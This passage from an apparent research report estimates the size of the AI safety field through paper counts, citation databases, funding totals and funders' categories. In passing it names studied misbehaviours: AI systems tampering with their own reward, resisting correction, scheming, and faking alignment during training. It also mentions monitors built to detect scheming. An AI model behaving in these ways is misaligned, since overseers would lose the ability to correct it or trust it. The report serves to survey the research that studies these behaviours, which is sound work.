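Conference papers are a poor guide to some of these subjects. The conference count includes 9 papers on control over eight years, whereas Arb Research listed 22 papers and posts on control in its 2025 review alone. The count's compilers acknowledge that a large part of safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. They say their figures measure how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

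### Recounting without the disputed areas

Removing subjects from the two lists changes the totals as follows.

| What the count includes | Conference count | Share | Silva | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 4.2% | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Without interpretability | 1,671 | 3.0% | 1,421 | 2.1% |
| Also without dangerous-capability evaluations | 1,616 | 2.9% | 1,410 | 2.0% |
| Also without adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | 833 | 1.5% | 737 | 1.1% |
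| Scalable oversight and agent foundations only | 191 | 0.3% | 150 | 0.2% |
| Agent foundations only | 27 | 0.05% | 37 | 0.05% |

Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers in the conference count and 35% in Silva's, compared with 20% of the technical staff in McAleese's table. Excluding interpretability therefore reduces a paper count by a larger share than a headcount.

Evaluations make up a larger share of the field's staff than of its papers. They account for about 17% of the technical staff in McAleese's count, but dangerous-capability evaluations make up only 2% of the safety papers in the conference count and 0.5% in Silva's. Adding Silva's 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness raises the share in Silva's count to just under 5%. The gap is probably partly because groups such as METR and the AI Security Institute publish many of their results as reports. Silva also left out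 the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often present new tests.

Neither list has a category for deep-learning science. Silva assigns learning theory and research on generalisation to general machine learning unless a paper has a safety focus, so the total already excludes much of this disputed area. Anyone who regards that work as alignment research would have to search tens of thousands of other papers to find it.

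The fourth row excludes most of the work on misuse and hostile users. This removes 783 papers from the conference count, more than the 712 on interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations. It removes 673 from Silva's count, fewer than the 772 on those two subjects. The remaining papers are mainly on alignment training, much of which is the kind of research Ngo places near capabilities.

### Separating interpretability from explainable AI

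Interpretability, the largest category, also has one of the hardest boundaries to draw. Its methods overlap with those of explainable AI, where researchers have long tried to show why a model reached a particular decision. The conference count puts the two in different classes but describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. The model's reasoning for classifying each paper is public, so others can check it.

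Under Silva's explicit rule, research that yields general insight into how models represent information or reason counts as safety, even if it studies a toy model. A paper that works out how a tiny network adds two numbers would therefore qualify. Explanations meant for people affected by a decision count as ethics, which would include a method for telling loan applicants why a bank's software rejected them. Methods for explaining the output of narrow or deployed models count as reliability, which would probably include one that highlights the part of an X-ray behind a diagnosis. ETO treats explainability as a safety topic, so it would normally include both the loan and X-ray papers.

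Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, grouped papers by their citations and picked out eight clusters, with 15,197 papers in total, that seemed to be mostly about robustness, interpretability or reward learning (teaching a system what its goal should be). The two interpretability clusters had 5,004 papers, about a third of the total. They wrote that deciding what belonged in these clusters was "far more of a judgment call" than for robustness. They rejected a cluster on language processing because it mixed general research with some work on how models represent language. Under Silva's rule, the papers on how models represent language could count as safety research.

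On its own, a content rule like this one would count papers by interpretability researchers motivated only by curiosity. Silva's first pass picked out 3,172 possible safety papers. Silva then used a model to judge how central the safety concern was to each paper and drop those where it was only a side note. This removed 990 papers and lowered the share from 4.6% to 3.1%, a larger effect than removing all 761 interpretability papers from the final list would have had.

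That judgment was also the least reliable in the study. When Silva had a different language model repeat it on a sample, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most papers pass. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of the 34 disagreements. The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first pass. This rate isn't comparable with the 75% agreement among ETO's staff, because most conference papers obviously have nothing to do with safety or ethics, whereas ETO had gathered articles that might.

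### Why the narrower definition gives a higher share

The conference count uses a narrower definition than ETO but finds a higher share of safety papers, 4.2% compared with 2%. Much of this difference is due to timing, since ETO's figure stops in 2023 and three quarters of the safety papers in the conference count date from 2025 and 2026. From 2019 to 2023, the three conferences accepted 22,661 papers, of which 215, or 0.9%, were about safety under the narrower definition. That is less than half of ETO's share for roughly the same years.

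The denominators also differ greatly. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's total must be about 2.25 million. ETO classifies all articles on robotics, computer vision and language processing as AI, so a paper about a strawberry-picking robot adds to the total and reduces safety's share. The three conferences select mainly for advances in machine learning itself.

In Silva's figures, papers on fairness and discrimination make up 2.6% of the collection, a larger share than ETO finds for all its safety topics combined. Specialist ethics conferences raise that share somewhat, but they supply only about a third of the ethics papers. ETO's definition would probably give a share several times higher than 2% if applied to leading conferences.

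A still narrower denominator gives even higher shares. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from companies such as Anthropic and universities such as Stanford. Between January 2020 and March 2025, safety and reliability accounted for 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14%) and 255 of 1,272 corporate ones (20%). The category is also broader than the one in the conference count because it includes reliability. The corporate figure covers only research that companies chose to publish, so it does not necessarily show that they are more committed to safety than universities.

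The best denominator depends on the purpose. ETO's 2% is a poor basis for comparing safety research with efforts to build more capable AI, because most of the 2.25 million articles in its denominator are probably what Ngo calls applications research. The conference figure suits that comparison better, although many conference papers don't advance AI in general either.

Definitions also affect growth rates. ETO's broad count grew by 312%, or about fourfold, between 2018 and 2023. The conference count rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023, but from only nine papers. Silva found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while ethics' share stayed between 5% and 7%. ETO's definition includes much of the slower-growing ethics research, which would lower the count's growth rate.

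Some of the growth in narrow counts may come from researchers who changed the systems they study. Under Silva's rule, attacks on narrow image classifiers count as reliability research, but attacks on large language models count as safety research. If a team attacked an image classifier in 2020 and a chatbot in 2025, only the later work would count as safety research, even though the team was still studying the same subject. This can't explain all of the growth, since interpretability research counts as safety even on toy models and has also grown a great deal, but it means the rise from 0.3% to 8.3% may overstate how much the field has grown.

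### Papers from outside the safety organisations

The conference count also includes a full-text search of safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A tie could be an author's affiliation or a line in the acknowledgements. For 2026, 954 of the 999 safety papers were retrieved, and ties were found for 150 of those (16%), compared with 5 out of 9 in 2019. The safety organisations publish more every year, but most of the growth has come from people outside them.

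The search missed some ties, such as a mentor thanked deep in an appendix, and its makers estimate that it overlooked about 10% of affiliations. Allowing for this would raise the share of 2026 papers with a known tie to the listed groups to about 17%. Even then, a count of people by employer, like McAleese's, would miss most of the people publishing safety papers at these conferences.

Many authors write about safety only occasionally, so McAleese's estimate of 604 technical FTEs can't simply be scaled up in proportion to the papers. Doing so would give about 3,800, roughly six times his figure. *Mind the Gap!* covers 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences, and 78% of their 20,690 authors appear on only one paper. A doctoral student who writes one safety paper in six years is a small fraction of an FTE, even before any discount for academic work. Safety organisations also publish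 much of their research outside conferences, so their share of the papers is lower than their share of the work.

An organization's paper count also depends on how credit is defined. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers in the conference count but had at least one author on 107. A university-led paper with one Google DeepMind coauthor is left out of the first figure but counts as a full paper in the second.

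### A database grown from citations

Another way to find safety papers is to follow citations. A newcomer to the field built a database this way in 2026, mainly to help researchers find relevant work. Claude first searched for AI safety papers and existing lists of them, finding about 350 papers. About 8,000 papers cited at least three of these, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as being about safety. With later additions, the database has nearly 4,000 papers, mostly from 2020 onwards.

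This method needs no list of conferences or employers, but its results depend heavily on the starting set. If the first 350 papers are mostly about language models, the search will find more papers about language models. It could miss a paper proving that a robot will never hit a bystander, which would count as safety research under ETO's definition but may cite only other engineering papers. Theory papers with short reference lists could also fall below the three-citation threshold.

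Like the conference count, the database underrepresents informal publications. Its creator acknowledged this for blog posts, and readers soon noticed that it lacked two papers from Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* and everything from *Distill*, an online journal known for early interpretability research. One reader asked for posts by particular alignment researchers to be added, and warned that aligning present-day models is different from aligning an overwhelming superintelligence. The database doesn't separate the two, so its total of nearly 4,000 doesn't show how much research Nguyen and Barnett would count.

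Its creator also thought that most of the papers were not substantive and that many academics write them to advance their careers. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason not to treat the 4,000 papers as equal contributions.

### Existential risk and the boundary of safety

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a systematic review to argue against viewing AI safety mainly in terms of existential risk. They searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search returned 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following references from 11 influential works. They kept 383 after discarding papers that gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use.

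The danger these papers addressed most often was noisy or unusual data, with 110 papers. Only 20 addressed what the review calls undesirable behaviour, such as AI systems that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. This group includes the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. Mechanistic interpretability was the main method of 21 papers, or 5.5%, far below its share in the two conference counts.

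Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, like that for aircraft and medicines. They think a focus on existential risk could drive away researchers with other concerns, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general. They still regard existential risk as a serious subject for research.

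Their search terms produced some of this breadth. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, so a search for it will turn up many papers on noisy data. They also ran the search in November 2023, before most of the growth in the conference count, and did not cover the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. Their review does show that a large peer-reviewed literature on safety has little to do with superintelligence. Nguyen and Barnett could accept this, since they complain that so few people work on superintelligence. Evidence for the three practical drawbacks would have to come from asking researchers and the public, not from a review of papers.

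Silva criticises the same focus but adopts the narrow definition because AI companies use similar definitions to decide which risks require action. Even so, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This count probably understates research on catastrophes, since people who study interpretability or scalable oversight often have the same dangers in mind.

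Silva's main finding is that only 8 of the safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that the definition explains some of this, because most research on social bias is assigned to the ethics class under the instructions. Silva therefore checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their class, and found that only 3 described racial harm in terms of safety. Several of the others show that filters for toxic language wrongly penalise speakers of African American English. ETO would ordinarily count such a paper as safety research, because it concerns a harmful side effect of a system in use.

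## Estimates of total funding

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders of AI safety work, with estimates of what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, keeps the list for people seeking grants or wanting to donate. The bulletin gives no overall total, but the rows in the 1 November 2026 edition add up to $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

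| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | What the money supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | "AI resilience", including defence against biological and cyber attacks |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Grants it directs for wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
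| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Safety and governance work in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Mostly existential risk from AI |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Projects chosen by invited evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Mostly academic research |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mostly individuals and new projects |
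| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Manifund describes many of these figures as best guesses and warns that some money may be counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. Manifund thinks this double counting makes little difference. Even if every dollar that BlueDot, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund expect to give in 2026 were also counted in another row, removing the repeats would lower the total by $68 million, less than 4%.

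Double counting is a greater risk when someone adds recipients' announcements to funders' totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and one other funder. The AI Safety Fund's own backers include AI companies, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

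### What Coefficient Giving's figure includes

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total, so the result depends heavily on which of its grants count. Manifund added up every public grant from two Coefficient Giving funds, which came to $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85 million from the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund. Neither fund pays only for technical research. The first gave $11.5 million over two years to a policy think tank, as listed in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

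Coefficient Giving has published two narrower figures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a total for technical AI safety alone. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) gives a wider total that also includes security and field-building (training programmes, events and similar support).

| Which of Coefficient Giving's grants count | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) |
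|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 46 | 157 |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 |
| Every public grant from the two funds | No figure | 409 |

Using $157 million instead of $409 million lowers Manifund's 2025 total from $566 million to $314 million. Even $314 million overstates funding for technical research, because several other funders also support governance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants came through three tracks called Main, Fairness and Freedom, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

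The $409 million also omits some safety grants. Coefficient Giving's $351 million is more than its public database shows for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund, so the database must be missing some grants. Manifund found that it lacks two of the largest grants of 2026: $160 million to Resolution and more than $70 million to Redwood Research.

The 2026 column is less reliable because much of it consists of plans. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it intends to give to all its causes, which include animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Funders also do not always give what they announce. The Navigation Fund once promised $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it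 had followed through.

### Growth and wider scope

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), which he updated in January 2025, uses a narrower definition. He counts research on risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, and leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. By this definition, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023.

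Anyone who compared this with Manifund's $409 million would conclude that the organisation's giving had grown ninefold in two years. Its technical total for 2025 was only 3.4 times McAleese's figure, and the remaining factor of 2.6 comes from counting more kinds of work. This split is approximate, because McAleese's $46 million is not purely technical. It includes $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which he describes elsewhere in the overview as a non-technical organisation. (Coefficient Giving's technical total for 2024 also happens to be $46 million, but it covers a different year and a different set of grants.)

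Coefficient Giving's own figures are better evidence of real growth, since they compare the same categories in successive years. From 2024 to 2025, its technical grants more than tripled and the wider total doubled. It expects the wider total to pass $1 billion in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure. In August 2026, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Growth since 2024 looks especially fast because funding was low that year. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field based on a database of events and grants up to June 2026, puts the organisation's technical safety funding at $81.7 million in 2021. By 2025, technical funding had not quite doubled from that peak. A single grant can also distort a year's total, as in 2017, when $30 million of the $43.2 million went to OpenAI for general support.

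Large grants often cover several years, but funders usually count the whole amount in the year they commit it. Coefficient Giving's 2026 total includes the Redwood grant, which covers two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. These two grants add $138 million to the 2026 total but provide about $58 million a year. Coefficient Giving also encourages the organisations it supports to budget for more computing power and higher salaries, so spending will probably rise faster than the number of researchers.

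Growth has been uneven among the older funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023 and $35 million in 2025, then recommended far more in 2026. McAleese estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4.3 million to AI safety in 2023. That fund gave $1.2 million in total in 2025 and closed in 2026. Longview more than doubled its giving between 2024 and 2025.

Totals for the field's whole history differ even more. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts $763.6 million in individual grants. The total in Trace, Manifund's database, was $2.8 billion when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026 and had reached $3.5 billion by November. Manifund includes rough estimates for funders that do not report their giving, and says that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels and may have made mistakes. Trace includes an estimated $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities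 Fund but itemises only 9% of it.

The lower total is certainly incomplete, because it includes only $335 million from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also gives two totals for Coefficient Giving, $176.8 million from individual grants and about $304.5 million from annual summaries. It doesn't add them because that would count the same dollars twice.

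### Government institutes

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the missing grants make this doubtful. The clearest official figures come from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million in each of the following four years. The 2025/26 amount is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, and adding it would raise Manifund's 2025 total by 15%.

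Apart from the AI Security Institute, the government programmes in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* add up to about $180 million, including $74 million from ARIA, another British agency. Even if all of this had been spent in 2025, total government spending that year, including the institute's, would have been $266 million. This is less than half of Manifund's total and below the $314 million that remains when only Coefficient Giving's technical grants are counted.

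DSIT does not say how much of the AI Security Institute's budget pays for evaluations. According to techUK (2025), a trade association, the institute's 2025 research agenda has three areas: priority risks, better evaluations, and alignment and control. These areas do not show how much of the work is evaluation, because research on a risk often involves testing. In its work on cyber misuse, for example, the institute studies how much AI systems can help with cyber attacks.

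Excluding evaluations therefore means choosing between rough classifications. McAleese's 2025 headcount puts the whole British institute under evaluations, so following it would remove all £66 million. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* instead puts about $159 million of British money under field-building. It classifies the American, Canadian and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office, with $76 million between them, under evaluations. Subtracting evaluations from that database would remove those four bodies but keep the British institute, even though it tests leading models before and after their release.

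Some of the institute's alignment funding is easier to identify. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the Alignment Project is distributing up to £27 million for research on AI systems that operate according to people's goals. But Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and several AI companies also contribute to the project, and nobody has published how much each gives. Adding the full £27 million to the other totals would count some of it twice.

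### Venture capital for interpretability

Investors have put far more into one interpretability company than most philanthropic funders give to the whole field in a year. Goodfire, which develops tools for understanding and editing AI models, raised $7 million in a seed round, then $50 million in 2025 (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A*) and $150 million in February 2026. The last round valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

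Adding Goodfire's 2025 funding round would raise Manifund's total for that year by 9%, to $616 million, and adding the company's 2026 round would raise the 2026 total by 8%, to $2 billion. The effect on interpretability alone would be far larger. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability in the field's history, and Goodfire has raised about 200 times as much.

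That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the $1 million is much too low. McAleese's overview lists a single interpretability grant of $2.6 million, which Open Philanthropy made to EleutherAI in November 2023. General support for research organisations also pays for interpretability, but a database that assigns each grant to one subject can easily leave out that funding.

One reason to leave venture capital out is that investors expect a return. Goodfire may also spend the money over several years, and some of it will go towards products and sales. The reason to include it is that it pays researchers whom many people count as part of the field. If a headcount includes Goodfire's researchers but a funding total excludes their salaries, dividing funding by headcount will understate the cost per researcher.

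Grants and investments are also becoming harder to tell apart. Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, was among Goodfire's investors in 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*, 2026). Coefficient Giving has begun investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Such an investment could count as safety funding, a donation to fight malaria, or both.

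*A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts venture capital separately from grants and finds $268.5 million for five companies. This includes a $50 million round for Goodfire, an interpretability company, but not Goodfire's other two rounds, which would bring the total to $425.5 million. The other $218.5 million of the reported total went to Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera, which work largely on AI security. Someone who excludes both interpretability and security from alignment would therefore exclude all of the venture capital.

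### Safety teams inside AI companies

Counting investments by company becomes absurd when a company does much more than safety research. By McAleese's reckoning, Anthropic had raised over $7 billion, more than 12 times Manifund's total for 2025, and most of a company like that has nothing to do with alignment. He estimated the cost of safety teams instead:

Annual contribution = number of people on the safety team × average gross salary × 2

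The factor of 2 covers payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and computing. McAleese based it on the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

| Company | Safety team in 2023 | Median gross salary | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 |
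| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 |

Multiplying the middle of each range by the cost per person gives $30.5 million. McAleese's model, which allows for uncertainty in the inputs, gives $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He uses a cost of $600,000 per person for Anthropic, but his rule of doubling the median salary gives $720,000. Correcting this would add about $3 million.

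The estimate changes much more depending on who counts as safety staff. The next table keeps McAleese's costs per person and uses his 2025 headcounts and Arb Research's estimate of 500 people who do post-training. It assumes that these 500 people and Meta's safety staff also cost $600,000 each.

| Who counts as safety staff | People | Annual cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta safety teams | 90 | 48 |
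| The same, without Anthropic's staff, whom McAleese lists under interpretability | 50 | 24 |
| All four teams and the post-training staff | 590 | 348 |

Excluding interpretability halves the first estimate, although it also removes Anthropic's alignment researchers. Including post-training multiplies the estimate by seven.

The estimate also depends heavily on salaries. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that people working on safety at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. At an average salary of $1 million, the same 90 people would cost $180 million under McAleese's formula. This would probably overstate their overheads, because office rent does not rise in proportion to salaries.

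McAleese's method is also inconsistent, because he wanted to estimate what the teams would cost at nonprofits but used the higher salaries that companies pay. If companies doubled researchers' pay to keep rivals from hiring them, his estimate of the teams' contribution to safety would double even if the teams did no more research.

The estimate is probably too low because it undercounts computing costs. McAleese thought companies such as OpenAI spent much more on computing than the nonprofits from which he took the factor of 2. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team the following May. A formula based on salaries would miss most of such a commitment, whether or not the company kept it.

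A commenter on the overview argued that companies fund some safety research anyway, because they need to steer a model to make it useful, and that some of this research, including interpretability, might increase the danger. Someone who accepts the first point could reasonably treat part of the $48 million as product development.

There seems to be no comparable estimate for 2025 or 2026. Most of the company figures that are public concern outside research. In October 2026, NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than McAleese's estimate for all four companies in 2023, though providing its own hardware may cost NVIDIA less than the stated value. Manifund's table omits both this commitment and a $5 million safety fund from Mercor, a company that sells AI training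 data.

### The 2025 total under different definitions

The table compares several totals for 2025 based on these figures. Each row after the second adds one kind of spending to the row above.

| What the total includes | $ million |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy, with only Coefficient Giving's technical grants | 314 |
| Philanthropy, with all of Manifund's rows | 566 |
| Also the AI Security Institute's budget | 652 |
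| Also the four companies' safety teams | 700 |
| Also Goodfire's 2025 funding round | 750 |
| Also post-training staff | 1,050 |

The larger totals mix grants with a government budget, estimated staff costs and money from investors, so they are only rough guides to annual spending. They also leave out research that universities fund themselves, which McAleese estimated at $220,000 to $64 million a year. Still, including post-training adds more to the total than the British institute, the company safety teams and Goodfire's funding round combined.

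None of these rows corresponds to Nguyen and Barnett's narrow count of people working directly on aligning superintelligence. Resolution's $160 million grant would make up most of any 2026 funding total based on that definition. The grant is more than Coefficient Giving spent on all technical safety research in 2025, and about 9% of what Manifund expects all its listed funders to give in 2026. *Regranting in 2026* notes that Timaeus has merged with Resolution, so part of the grant will pay for deep-learning science. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had awarded about $207,000 in grants and prizes by the end of September.

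## How funders sort their grants

Funders help define the field when they write calls for proposals, because applicants must describe their work in terms that fit the call. Most of the large research programmes fund interpretability, deep-learning science and evaluations, but under different headings.

### What the programmes say they fund

The most detailed list is in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research. Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million over five months. It was mainly concerned with misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. The call lists 21 research areas in five clusters. One cluster, adversarial machine learning, covers exercises in which one team tries to make a system obey its rules and another tries to break the system. Another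 cluster covers sophisticated misbehaviour, such as pretending to be aligned during training.

Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas it was most eager to fund and put a dagger beside three for which it would set a high bar. One of the three was "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence", the area closest to Nguyen and Barnett's narrow count. Still, one of Open Philanthropy's two stated motivations was to find safety techniques that would work on AI far beyond human level, and it hoped to find them partly through research in other clusters. It also warned that the list favoured subjects its grant evaluators knew well.

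Coefficient Giving's current fund names are much broader. Its Navigating Transformative AI Fund is meant to make a global catastrophe less likely and prepare society for much more advanced AI, according to *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, Research Connect's listing for grant seekers. The fund supports technical safety, governance and capacity building, so readers can't tell from its name whether a grant paid for alignment research.

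The British government's Alignment Project uses "alignment" in two senses. When the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the project in 2025, it asked applicants to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they may attempt, which it labelled "AI Control", or how to design systems that do not attempt them, which it labelled "AI Alignment". But on the project's website, UK AISI defines alignment more broadly, as developing systems that operate according to our goals, and includes keeping them under human oversight and control. All the project's grants count as alignment in the wider sense, but a reader who uses the narrower one would have to exclude the control grants.

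Schmidt Sciences launched its programme as "AI Safety Science", with $10 million for 27 projects (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025), and has since changed the name. Its later agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), treats misalignment as a unifying theme but also covers robustness, failures of evaluation and the risks of many AI systems interacting. A search for programmes with "safety" in their names would find the first call but miss the second.

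The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Of these, only model safety could clearly include alignment research. "Resilience" has a different meaning in UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, which announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each to protect critical infrastructure and systems such as financial markets and healthcare from AI-related disruption.

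The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most general aim, the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, publishes priorities that include speed limits for AI development, liability laws, off-switches and safety specifications. Most of these are policies and safeguards he would like to see, so they are little help in sorting the fund's research grants by subject.

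### Where the disputed areas go

Interpretability is the largest cluster in Open Philanthropy's call, with 7 of the 21 areas. Only one of the seven, applying interpretability to useful and realistic tasks, has a star. Open Philanthropy noted that such methods had rarely outperformed methods that do not look inside the model. Removing this cluster would also remove work that some people would not call interpretability, such as training small models to do more of their reasoning in ordinary language. It would leave some interpretability work in another cluster, which includes research that uses a model's internal activity to estimate how often it will do something very rare and harmful. Open Philanthropy put unlearning, which the three surveys of agendas all classified differently, under adversarial machine learning.

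Schmidt Sciences runs a separate interpretability programme, described in *AI Interpretability*, but the programme's scope does not match the field of interpretability either. Its 2026 call offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in language models. The call excluded interpretability research with no clear application to deception, such as a better way to train sparse autoencoders that nobody had tested for monitoring or steering a model. Yet it allowed some work that does not examine a model's internals, including prompts that make a model easier to monitor. The *Trustworthy AI* agenda also includes research on how models represent beliefs and goals internally. Subtracting the interpretability programme from the foundation's safety grants would therefore leave some interpretability research in the total.

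The Alignment Project includes interpretability for a reason most alignment researchers would recognise, which is to find out whether people can tell when an AI system is lying. UK AISI's *Interpretability* also considers whether a lie detector developed on today's models would work on more capable ones.

The project also goes furthest in funding deep-learning science. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks why some learning rates and batch sizes work better than others, and what determines how quickly models improve with scale. (The learning rate controls how much a network changes at each training step, and the batch size is the number of examples it processes in that step.) These questions would interest anyone trying to build a more capable model. The institute argues that a good theory of training could help developers forecast when a model is likely to start scheming and intervene before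 it does harm.

This reasoning extends even to research on optimisers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one of the first 60 projects, in which Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict the solution that training will reach. They will test whether developers can use this to steer training towards aligned solutions, and whether a change in the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. The project is alignment research by its funder's label and its stated goal, but much of it would be close to capabilities research on Ngo's grid.

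Open Philanthropy's call has a smaller place for such work, under the theoretical study of inductive biases. These biases lead a network to learn one solution when many others fit its training data equally well. The funder wanted to know, among other things, how likely they are to produce a scheming model.

Open Philanthropy divided evaluations between two funding calls. Its technical safety call covered tests of whether people could contain misaligned models and whether models could hide dangerous behaviour, while another call covered tests of capabilities. This resembles the distinction between testing what a model would do and testing what it can do, but only imperfectly, because hiding dangerous behaviour is also an ability.

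Schmidt Sciences treats evaluation as a science that needs improving. It wants evidence that a test measures what it is meant to, predicts behaviour in real use, and stays informative when developers train models to pass it. Its 2026 call lists benchmarks without a credible argument of this kind among the common reasons proposals fail (Schmidt Sciences, 2026). The Alignment Project also prioritises "Benchmark design and evaluation", according to Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*.

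Two older programmes covered different parts of the disputed areas. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on one of them, its safe-learning programme, in 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. In the programme's text, the foundation invited methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" to find behaviour that outside testing would miss.

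The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million fund in October 2023, mainly for red-teaming and evaluations. The forum's later calls for proposals also covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and synthetic content. Of the 11 grants it announced from those calls, one pays Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and another pays the California Institute of Technology to detect biological threats that mimic proteins. Both count as AI safety grants, but only the first has much to do with alignment.

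In the table, "implied" means that the programme's wording leaves room for the work without naming it.

| Programme | Stated aim | Interpretability | Deep-learning science | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's technical call, 2025 | Understand and control AI that may be misaligned | Named | Named | Named, with capability tests in another call |
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund | Reduce catastrophic risk and prepare society for advanced AI | Implied | Implied | Implied |
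| Alignment Project | Make AI operate according to people's goals | Named | Named | Named |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Understand, predict and control risks from the most advanced AI | Implied | Named | Named |
| Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call, 2026 | Detect and reduce deceptive behaviour | Named, if it concerns deception | Absent | Named, if they concern deception |
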